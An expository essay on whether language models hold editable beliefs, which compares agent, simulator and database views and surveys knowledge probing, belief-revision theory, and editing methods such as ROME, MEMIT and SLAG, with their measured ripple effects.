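# Can language models have editable beliefs? The agent, simulator and database views

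## What a belief is, and what it would take to edit one in a language model

Model editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact without retraining it from scratch. Researchers use it to keep models up to date, remove sensitive information and correct single mistakes, and they often call this editing the model's beliefs. Philosophers have argued for decades about how a rational person should change her mind, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing faces the same unsolved problems. Talk of editing beliefs also assumes that a language model has beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

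Hase and colleagues give an example typical of editing datasets. The Space Needle is an observation tower in Seattle, and a typical model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle". A researcher edits the model so that it writes "London" instead. Researchers treat such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) and replace the object. The editing algorithm usually receives only the prompt and the new answer, without a source or evidence for the claim. The researcher then checks whether other facts that depend on the tower's location have changed to match and whether unrelated facts have stayed the same.

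Calling this a change of belief combines three separate questions. The first is whether the model believes anything about the Space Needle, before or after the edit. The second is whether a belief that changed belonged to the model or to some speaker whose way of talking the model imitates. The third is whether the change was a revision, like the one a person makes on learning something new, or whether the researcher merely overwrote one answer with another. Even if the model has beliefs, the edit may not have been a revision. If a surgeon could install opinions in a patient, the patient would be a real believer but would not have revised anything.

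### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "The cat sat on the", where the model assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating until the answer is complete. The edit changes the most likely continuation of the Space Needle prompt from "Seattle" to "London".

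A language model computes these probabilities from two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are temporary, and the model computes them anew for each text it processes. That text is called the context, and in a conversation it includes everything the user and the model have written so far. If a user types that the Space Needle is now in London, the model may well answer "London" for the rest of that conversation, because the new context produces new activations. The next user will still get "Seattle", whereas an edit to the weights would affect both users.

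Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts how a vast number of existing texts continue, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actual continuations more probable. In post-training, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the weights are adjusted again to make highly rated answers more likely. Post-training turns a general predictor of text into the Assistant, the character who speaks by default in a chat. Goldstein and Levinstein note that neither stage directly rewards truth, since pretraining rewards plausible continuations and post-training rewards answers that people like. Raters do tend to like true answers, though, and much of the later argument depends on how strong that tendency is.

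Activations can carry information that never shows in the output, and researchers look for it with probes. A probe is a small separate program, usually a simple classifier, trained to predict some feature of the text from the model's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on lists of moves in Othello, a board game played on 64 squares, without describing the board or the rules to it. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

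A truth probe applies the same method to true and false statements. The researcher runs statements already known to be true or false through the model, records the activations, trains the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and tests it on new statements. To check the Space Needle edit, the researcher can run the probe on "The Space Needle is in London". If the edit changed more than the model's output, a probe that classed this sentence as false before the edit should now class it as true. But a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. In the Othello case, a complex enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. Researchers therefore also alter the activations and check whether the model's output changes to match. They still disagree about how reliable truth probes are.

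### What counts as believing something

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. Beliefs can be about ordinary things, and the believer need not be thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. More precisely, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, is mistaken if the world is otherwise, and guides what its holder says and does.

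Knowledge requires more than belief, since a person knows only what is true and what she has good grounds for. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they plainly know the capital of France and to know something is to believe it. A reader can learn facts from a dictionary, and a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed by, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They only carry information, and the same might be true of a model that reliably produces "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is. The difference between belief and knowledge also matters to editing. The Space Needle is not in London, so an edit could at most make a model believe that it is, not know it.

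Imagining also differs from believing, although both represent the world. Someone who falsely believes he is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. A model can write a story in which the Space Needle overlooks the Thames without believing that it does, just as a novelist can. Hofweber and colleagues take truth to be the standard of correctness that distinguishes belief. Whether anything inside a model is subject to that standard became a central debate in 2024.

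Philosophers differ on what else makes a state a belief, and their accounts lead to different tests of the edited model. Most philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism, which holds that a person believes that the Space Needle is in London if her mind contains a representation with that content and the representation plays the right role. To play that role, the representation must be ready for use, not just stored, when she draws conclusions or works out how to get what she wants. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. Testing the edited model for such a belief would mean finding an internal state with the content that the Space Needle is in London, then establishing that the same state is used when the model answers a different question, such as which currency a visitor needs at the ticket desk.

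How far the change ought to spread depends on how a mind stores its beliefs. If it stores them like a map, moving one landmark changes its distance and direction from everything else at once, but if it stores them like a list of sentences, rewriting one leaves the others unchanged until the holder draws the inferences. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe a related dispute about people. Some theorists put all of a person's beliefs in one connected web, while others divide them among separate fragments, with copies of the same belief in several places. If beliefs are fragmented, a person can update one and leave a closely related one untouched. An edited model that writes "London" and then recommends a hotel in Seattle has made a mistake, but this mistake does not prove that the model has no beliefs, because a person with fragmented beliefs could make it too.

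Dispositionalists attach much less importance to what is inside the believer. For them, someone who believes that the Space Needle is in London tends to say so when asked, accept what follows from it, show surprise on finding it false, and rely on it when making plans. A test for this belief in a language model would therefore be broad. It would ask the question in many wordings and several languages, request directions, and give the model a trip to book. A single sentence completion is weak evidence of the belief because it shows only one of these many dispositions.

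This account has well-known difficulties that also apply to language models. What people do depends on their other beliefs and desires, so no fixed list of behaviours identifies a given belief. People also conceal beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Similarly, a model that believed the Space Needle was in London would not say so if it followed an instruction never to discuss London. Later dispositionalists responded by including dispositions to have private episodes, such as silently feeling surprised. This is harder to apply to language models because it is unclear whether they have such episodes.

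According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, its most prominent defender along with Donald Davidson, distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the system's parts do what they are for (the design stance), or credit the system with beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them (the intentional stance). On Dennett's account, having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in a way that is hard to predict from the physical or design stance but fits a fairly simple pattern from the intentional stance. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would qualify, and he was even willing to speak of the beliefs of a thermostat, which registers the warmth of a room and acts on it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that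 in the classic literature such devices counted as believers only on strongly dispositional accounts. They add that language models may satisfy a wider range of theories, if their capacity to represent the world is complex enough.

On the interpretationist test, the edited model believes the Space Needle is in London if crediting it with that belief predicts something that a plain description of the edit does not. The bare completion doesn't pass this test, because the researcher's edit raised the probability of "London" after the prompt, which is enough to explain the output. If the model also suggests taking the Underground, gives the entry price in pounds and disputes a claim that the tower overlooks Puget Sound, the belief explains a good deal. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat here is instability. A slight change in the wording of a question can produce very different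 behaviour, which disrupts the pattern that would justify crediting the model with the belief. Dennett and Davidson also allow that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. "It believes the tower is in London" and "it believes the tower is in Seattle and is playing along" could be such a pair.

Many philosophers in each of these camps are functionalists, who classify a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Beliefs typically arise from evidence, and the Space Needle edit supplies none. A dispositionalist can ignore this, since only effects matter to her. A functionalist who also counts causes can reply that beliefs only typically arise from evidence, so an occasional belief can have an unusual cause. That reply is weaker if most such states in a model have unusual causes, so it matters whether a model ever acquires them by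 responding to evidence.

### What rational revision requires

Suppose the model does believe that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Two classical theories describe how a rational believer would come to think it is in London. The theories are related. In *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, Lin (2022) traces the axioms of the one for all-or-nothing belief to Bayesian work by William Harper and Isaac Levi on changes of certainty.

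AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It deals with full belief, where one either believes a sentence or does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents a believer by a set of sentences K that already contains everything that follows from it, which is more than any real person manages. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, together with whatever else must go so that the rest no longer implies it. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the whole consistent. To revise by a sentence p, the believer contracts by its negation and then expands by p:

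K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle is to accept that it is in London. They also believe that Seattle and London are different cities, and that no tower stands in two cities at once. Together these three beliefs imply that the Space Needle is not in London, so the believer must give up at least one of them before accepting the new claim. Logic alone does not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning roughly their usefulness in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched. A general principle about towers and cities explains far more than the location of one tower, so the believer gives up the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They also give up any other belief that would lead back to it, such as the belief that the tower is a short walk from downtown Seattle.

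The basic AGM postulates require that the revised beliefs include the new sentence and that they be consistent if the new sentence is itself consistent. But they also allow a believer to discard all her old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them, keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. Later theorists added conditions of relevance to rule this out, and people who edit models want much the same thing. For example, an edit about the tower should not change the model's answers about Napoleon.

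Logicians also separate revision in the narrow sense, where the believer learns more about an unchanged world, from updating, where the world itself has changed. An edit that places the Space Needle in London could mean that it was always there, and so never opened in Seattle in 1962, or that it opened in Seattle and was moved last year. The edit consists only of a prompt and an answer, so it doesn't specify which. AGM-style theory has an operation called replacement, which resembles what the researcher wants because it swaps one sentence for another, but it works on the whole logically closed set, so the sentence's consequences change too.

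Bayesian theory uses credences, which are strengths of belief from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two main steps in conditionalization, the theory's rule for changing credences. A person first sets the credence of every possibility that the new evidence excludes to zero, then rescales the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1. For example, somebody might consider three possibilities about the tower and then learn that its ticket desk accepts pounds.

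| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| In Seattle, desk takes dollars only | 0.96 | 0 |
| In Seattle, desk also takes pounds | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| In London, desk takes pounds | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Her credence in London has gone from 0.03 to 0.75, although nobody told her where the tower is. The two surviving possibilities keep their ratio of one to three, because the news gives her no reason to favour either. If she had learned for certain that the tower is in London, both Seattle rows would have dropped to zero, and her credence that the desk takes pounds would have risen from 0.04 to 1 without further instruction. An edit that raised her credence in London to 1 but left her credence in pounds at 0.04 would produce a combination that the rule cannot.

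The result also depends on her starting credences. If she had given 0.02 to each of the two possibilities that involve pounds, the same news would have left her with a credence of 0.5 in London. Hase and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge whether a model has responded rationally to a new claim without knowing its background beliefs.

Grace Helton has argued that a person who cannot give up a belief in the face of strong counter-evidence does not really hold it. A model's weights are frozen in use, so her argument seems to imply that models have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does respond to examples and corrections within a conversation, so its temporary states change with the evidence even if its stored ones do not. They may be right about conversations, but their reply does little to show that the Space Needle edit changes a belief. That edit alters the stored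 states directly and need not use whatever ability the model has to weigh what it reads.

### Agent, simulator or database

Suppose the edited model completes the original prompt with "London" but proposes a flight to Seattle when a user asks it to plan a visit to the Space Needle. How we should interpret these two answers depends on what a language model is.

On the agent view, the model, or the Assistant that post-training produces, has beliefs of its own. It has one outlook on the world, however patchy, and its answers express that outlook. The researcher changed, or tried to change, the model's belief about where the tower stands. The flight to Seattle is a fault, either in the editing method, which did not carry the change through, or in the model, which is bad at keeping its beliefs consistent. The model is subject to the same norms of rationality as a person who says a shop is shut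 and then goes there to buy milk.

The simulator view starts from the fact that pretraining text has many authors who disagree with one another. A model can better predict what comes next if it represents what the author of a given passage is likely to think. Hase and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Jacob Andreas for the proposal that only these imitated speakers have beliefs. On this view, the edit changed the model's representation of what some speaker believes, but we can't tell which speaker from a bare prompt and answer. It may have changed the beliefs of an encyclopedia article's narrator but not those of the travel agent the model imitates when planning a trip. If so, the narrator and the travel agent disagree, and neither has contradicted himself. One can also hold the simulator view of a model after pretraining and the agent view of the same model after post-training.

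On the database view, the model stores and recombines what people wrote and believes none of it. The people who build and maintain a database aim to keep its contents true and consistent, but the database itself has no such aim. Hase and colleagues remark that on this view any inconsistency in the model's output would be our own fault. The researcher changed one entry and missed the others that depend on it. The edit changed no belief about the Space Needle, so it can't be a rational or irrational revision of one, and the flight to Seattle means that the researcher has more entries to correct.

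## 2019 to 2022: language models as stores of facts that can be overwritten

The database view took shape in 2019, when researchers asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Building a knowledge base from text is laborious because programs must find the names in each sentence, identify what each name refers to, and classify the relation between them, and a mistake at one stage leads to errors at the next. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on the text, and anyone can query it in ordinary sentences.

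Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested the idea by turning each triple into a sentence with its object missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". They then ranked about 21,000 candidate words by the probability the model assigned to them. They counted a model as knowing a fact if the right word came first, which is a much weaker standard than the philosophical one for knowledge.

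The strongest of the six models was BERT-large, which has 340 million weights and was trained to restore hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. Averaged over 41 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional program that extracted triples from sentences known to state these facts scored 33.8%, even with generous help in matching names. BERT-large did better on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5%) than on relations where both sides can have many partners (24.3%). On 305 general questions it scored 17.4%, against 37.5% for a system that could look up Wikipedia articles.

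A program that always gave the most common answers for a relation, whatever the subject, would have scored 22% on Wikidata, so part of the score needs no memory of particular facts. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding the sentences that state the facts. But they regarded their scores as a lower bound, because another wording of the same query sometimes worked better. They noted that a conventional knowledge base is also sensitive to wording, since it returns nothing if a user asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is named "works-for".

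Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used real questions instead of blanks. They trained Google's T5 models further on pairs of questions and answers, then tested them on new questions without any documents to consult. Larger models did better. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz leagues, the version with 220 million weights scored 29.1% and the version with 11 billion scored 50.1%. Further training at restoring missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the larger model's score to 60.5%. Automatic marking may have understated such results. When the researchers checked 150 answers marked wrong on another set of questions, only 62% were really wrong.

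T5 lacked some basic features of a database, however. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that it produced realistic but made-up answers when uncertain, that nobody could tell where in its weights a fact was, and that they had no way to update or remove one. Changing a record is one of the simplest database operations, but nobody yet knew how to do the equivalent in a language model.

### Negated and misleading prompts

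A database that records that birds can fly will not return "fly" when someone asks what birds cannot do. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" or a similar word to Petroni's sentences and found that BERT-large often gave the same answer as before. It completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and it gave "Plato" both as the person Platonism is named after and as the person it is not named after. On the largest group of Wikidata facts, its top answers to a sentence and its negation were the same 45% of the time. For one version of ELMo, another model in the study, they were the same 89% of the time.

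The same researchers also found that a misleading word in front of the sentence could change BERT-large's answer, whereas a database record doesn't depend on what the user typed a moment earlier. BERT-large completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk", and after "Kiev?" it gave a man's birthplace as Kiev instead of Moscow. The researchers used only facts that BERT-large had previously got right. On the largest Wikidata group, it got about 60% of these facts wrong when the misleading word was a wrong answer it had ranked highly, and 41% wrong even when twenty neutral sentences such as "Good to know" came between that word and the sentence. With a random word such as "Dinosaurs?", it got only 22% wrong.

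Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models relied more on fairly shallow pattern matching than on recalling facts. This is also a problem for the agent view of these models, because a believer must be able to tell a claim from its denial, and BERT's completions often didn't reflect the difference. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a survey, lists similar findings, including cases where BERT could guess an answer from superficial cues in the wording.

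But another experiment suggests that the trouble with negation came partly from how the models were trained. The two researchers trained a BERT model from scratch to fill in blanks in invented statements, half of them negative, and it completed only about 20% of unseen statements correctly. After further training to label statements as true or false, it classified every unseen one correctly. None of these models had gone through the post-training that produces a chat assistant, so the results are weak evidence of how current assistants handle the word "not".

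### Feed-forward layers as memories

To overwrite a fact, a researcher needs some idea of where the model stores it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, and the feed-forward part, also called an MLP, then transforms each vector separately. The feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

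Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these parts work like a lookup table. Leaving out minor terms, the calculation is:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the token's vector, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a function that typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. Multiplying x by a key measures how well the two match. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches x.

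The researchers examined a model with 16 layers, each containing 4,096 key-value pairs. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 passages of training text that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to passages ending in a range of times. In the upper layers, a value's top prediction was the word that followed its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

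A typical passage activated hundreds of these key-value pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. The output blends many values, so the pairs are not records of facts, and no single pair need hold the location of the Space Needle. Researchers still use the lookup-table description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these pairs with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into recognisable features.

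### How ROME overwrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the idea of a memory to develop an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. One of its examples edits the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, and the steps for London are the same.

The first task is to find where the model retrieves the old fact, which the researchers did by causal tracing. They run the model on the prompt normally and save all its activations. Then they run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually destroys the right answer. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally they repeat the noisy run, but copy one of the saved activations back into its place. The recovery in the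 probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation contributes:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

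They then chose one of these middle layers and treated W, the second matrix of its feed-forward part, as an associative memory, in which multiplying W by a key vector k retrieves a value Wk. Geva pictured one memory per row, but here the matrix stores all its associations together. To find the Space Needle's key, k\*, they put the name after 50 short random pieces of text and averaged the activations entering W at the name's last token, so the key represents the tower and not its location.

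Next, still without changing any weights, an algorithm searches for a vector v\* to use as the new value. When v\* replaces the layer's normal output at the end of the tower's name, the model should complete the prompt with "London". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step writes the new pair into the matrix:

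Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The expression v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the researcher wants and the value the matrix currently returns. C is a matrix of statistics about the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. The added term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this structure leaves a trace in the weights that can help identify the edited layer.

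Multiplying the new matrix by k\* returns exactly v\*, because the denominator of Λ cancels. The same algebra shows what happens to everything else in the matrix. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, by the fraction

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

of the full change. If this fraction is zero, the other key's value stays as it was. If it is 0.1, the value moves by a tenth of the change made for the Space Needle. ROME picks the update that disturbs the stored pairs least overall, but subjects whose keys overlap with the tower's will still shift.

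Meng and his co-authors tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false claims that models initially find improbable. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary further training on the new claim changed the target just as reliably, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

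The edits also affected text beyond the original prompt. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had often worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. By the interpretationist test, this looks a little like belief, because we could predict the new sentences by assuming that the model thinks Curie was a doctor. Meng and colleagues concluded more cautiously that an edited model will guess plausible new facts with no basis in evidence.

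MEMIT, the successor to ROME, computes changes for many facts together and spreads them over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEMIT handles about a hundred times as many edits as other methods.

### What a real database would do

Suppose a well-designed database has one table that gives each landmark's city and another that gives each city's country and currency. A clerk changes the Space Needle's city from Seattle to London. The clerk has to do this in the Space Needle's row, because the tower's city is stored nowhere else. Every query that uses the changed entry then gives a new answer. For example, a query for the currency used at the tower's ticket desk now returns pounds, because it finds the city in the first table and looks up that city's currency in the second. A search for landmarks in London now includes the tower. Queries that don't use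 the changed entry, such as those about the tower's height or the location of Big Ben, give the same answers as before.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models behave this way. They made thousands of edits from Wikidata triples and asked about facts within two steps of each edit. In one example, they gave the singer Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only edits that worked on the original prompt, and only questions the model could answer correctly beforehand, so ignorance of the surrounding facts cannot explain the failures. The table shows how often GPT-2 answered correctly after such edits, averaged over three sets.

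| Test | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows logically | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A fact about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| A question that reaches the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% | 39.1% |

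Edits carried over to other names for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, at least 86.8% of the time. Most other queries that should have reflected the edit did not return the right answer. The last row of the table weakens the comparison with a database just as much. After an edit, GPT-2 gave wrong answers to most questions about the same subject whose answers should not have changed. ROME's key stands for the whole subject, which may explain some of this damage. It can't explain all of it, because MEND, which edits the model differently, did slightly worse on the same test.

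When ROME failed to update related facts, the edit had usually disturbed them. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures for each of three models and found the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model either declined to answer, with words like "unknown", or produced a wrong object or unrelated text. If the researcher had only missed some dependent entries, the model should have kept giving the old answers in these cases too.

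The failures were worst for well-known subjects, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME on GPT-J, a model of 6 billion weights, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Larger models did better after ROME edits, but leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", improved results more. This method beat ROME by 29 points on average with LLaMA, a model of 7 billion weights. LLaMA could therefore work out many consequences of a claim in its prompt that it missed when ROME had written the claim into its weights.

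Repeated edits make the side effects worse. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers edited up to 2,000 facts from CounterFact one after another in GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, each further edit did more damage to neighbouring facts. The model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes such side effects mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space. One would expect something similar from ROME's formula, because an edit spreads to keys that overlap with the edited one, and keys can overlap even when the facts are not logically connected.

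These problems persisted in later models. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse the more reasoning steps separate the edit from the question. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the hardest kind of ripple effect. Its method guides edits with explicit logical rules, which the designer of an ordinary database would write into the queries.

### Where the edit works and which way the fact runs

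ROME was based on the idea that a fact should be edited in the layers where causal tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. They edited each fact at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. The two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet ROME worked well at nearly every layer they tried.

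They suspected the task explained this result, since inserting a new fact might not require finding the old one. So they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. Their tests used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion weights, and they cautioned that larger models might behave differently.

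A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override information built up in others. If so, ROME may add a correction that overrides the old information while leaving it in the model. Causal tracing may still correctly show where a fact passes through the activations, but that does not establish where an edit would work best.

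Meng and colleagues noticed that an edit changes a fact in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so a researcher has to make two edits. Berglund, Tong and colleagues later found the same asymmetry in ordinary training, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

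Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one direction. Changing how the model learns does help. When they trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, performance on reversed questions rose sharply. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that on one reversal task a Llama model scored 0%, while GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, scored about 80%.

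### A store with a bad index

A printed telephone directory shows why these failures do not refute the database view. Its entries are sorted by name, so a reader can quickly find a number from a name but would have to go through every page to find a name from a number. The directory contains all the information, and it has no beliefs. If the same subscriber appears on several pages, correcting one page leaves the others out of date. A store with a poor index, duplicate entries and overlapping records could fail every test that Cohen, Hase and Berglund set.

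Some direct evidence suggests that models hold information that a given question fails to bring out. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that a few worked examples in the prompt drastically improve a model's answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, with no change to its weights. But *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that the language model BART had trouble both remembering details and using what it remembered to answer questions. A wrong answer alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model failed to remember a fact or failed to use it.

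The results rule out a simpler version of the view, in which each fact has one record and an edit replaces it cleanly. This matters for anyone who wants to call an edit a change of belief, because a model can give the new answer to the original prompt, which is the usual test of success, and still get most related questions wrong. But defenders of the agent view can accept this, since a person with fragmented beliefs may also fail to draw an obvious conclusion. Many people who can recite a poem forwards, for example, could not say which line comes before a given one.

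The better scores for facts placed in the prompt are harder to interpret. An agent theorist can say that the model reasons well about a claim when it reads it, and that ROME bypasses this ability. A database theorist can answer that a query also looks up one entry and combines it with another. The prompt also began with "Imagine that", so the model's answers may have described an imagined world that no one, including the model, believed in.

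## 2021 to 2023: whether beliefs belong to the model or to the authors it imitates

The researchers who compared language models to databases mostly wrote about stored knowledge. Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) preferred the word "belief" in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*. The title of their first version, circulated in 2021, included the question of whether language models have beliefs, which they dropped from the published title. They chose "belief" because knowledge requires more than belief, so it is harder to show that a model knows something than that it believes it. They also mainly wanted to correct false answers, which can express beliefs but not knowledge.

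They tested for beliefs much as a dispositionalist would, by measuring whether a model gave the same answer when a question was reworded and whether it accepted what followed from that answer. They related these measurements to criteria that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak had proposed for ascribing beliefs to animals.

### Measuring and changing factual beliefs

The models they tested had about 100 million weights and were further trained either to classify claims as true or false or to answer questions. The models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time on zsRE, a collection of questions, but only 25.8% of the time on facts from Wikidata. They were much more consistent when their original answer was correct, at 91.8% on zsRE compared with 61.4% when it was wrong.

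The models' answers about logical consequences were consistent far more often in one direction than in the other. When a model correctly judged a claim such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it was also right about a consequence, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. But a model could do this by getting the two facts right separately, so the researchers also looked at cases where the model got the consequence wrong. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time.

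To change a belief, Hase and colleagues trained a second network to edit the first. ROME computes an edit from a formula, whereas this second network, a learned optimiser, takes in the gradient (which shows how each weight would have to move to make the new answer likelier) and puts out a change to the weights. Nicola De Cao and colleagues had already built such an editor, KnowledgeEditor. Hase's group trained it differently and called the result SLAG, for "sequential, local and generalizing". SLAG learns to make several small changes in place of one large one:

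θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + g(x, ŷ, y\*, θₖ)

Here θ is the model's weights, x the question, ŷ the current answer, y\* the answer the researcher wants and g the learned optimiser. Depending on the dataset, the training can penalise the optimiser when the edited model misses the new answer, contradicts it when the question is reworded, gets its consequences wrong, or changes its predictions about other facts. Some of those other facts concern the same subject as the edit, which makes the predictions about them harder to preserve. The researchers also trained the optimiser on several edits in a row, since a developer usually has more than one mistake to correct.

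The table compares SLAG with KnowledgeEditor and with ordinary gradient descent, which trains the model further on the new answer. The facts come from Wikidata.

| Method | Edits in a row | Gives the new answer | Gives it under other wordings | Keeps its answers to unrelated questions about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 98.1% | 68.8% | 41.5% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 1 | 74.6% | 58.1% | 40.8% |
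| SLAG | 1 | 87.6% | 80.7% | 47.9% |
| Gradient descent | 10 | 56.8% | 54.5% | 6.4% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 10 | 0% | 40.8% | 0% |
| SLAG | 10 | 58.3% | 65.5% | 7.4% |

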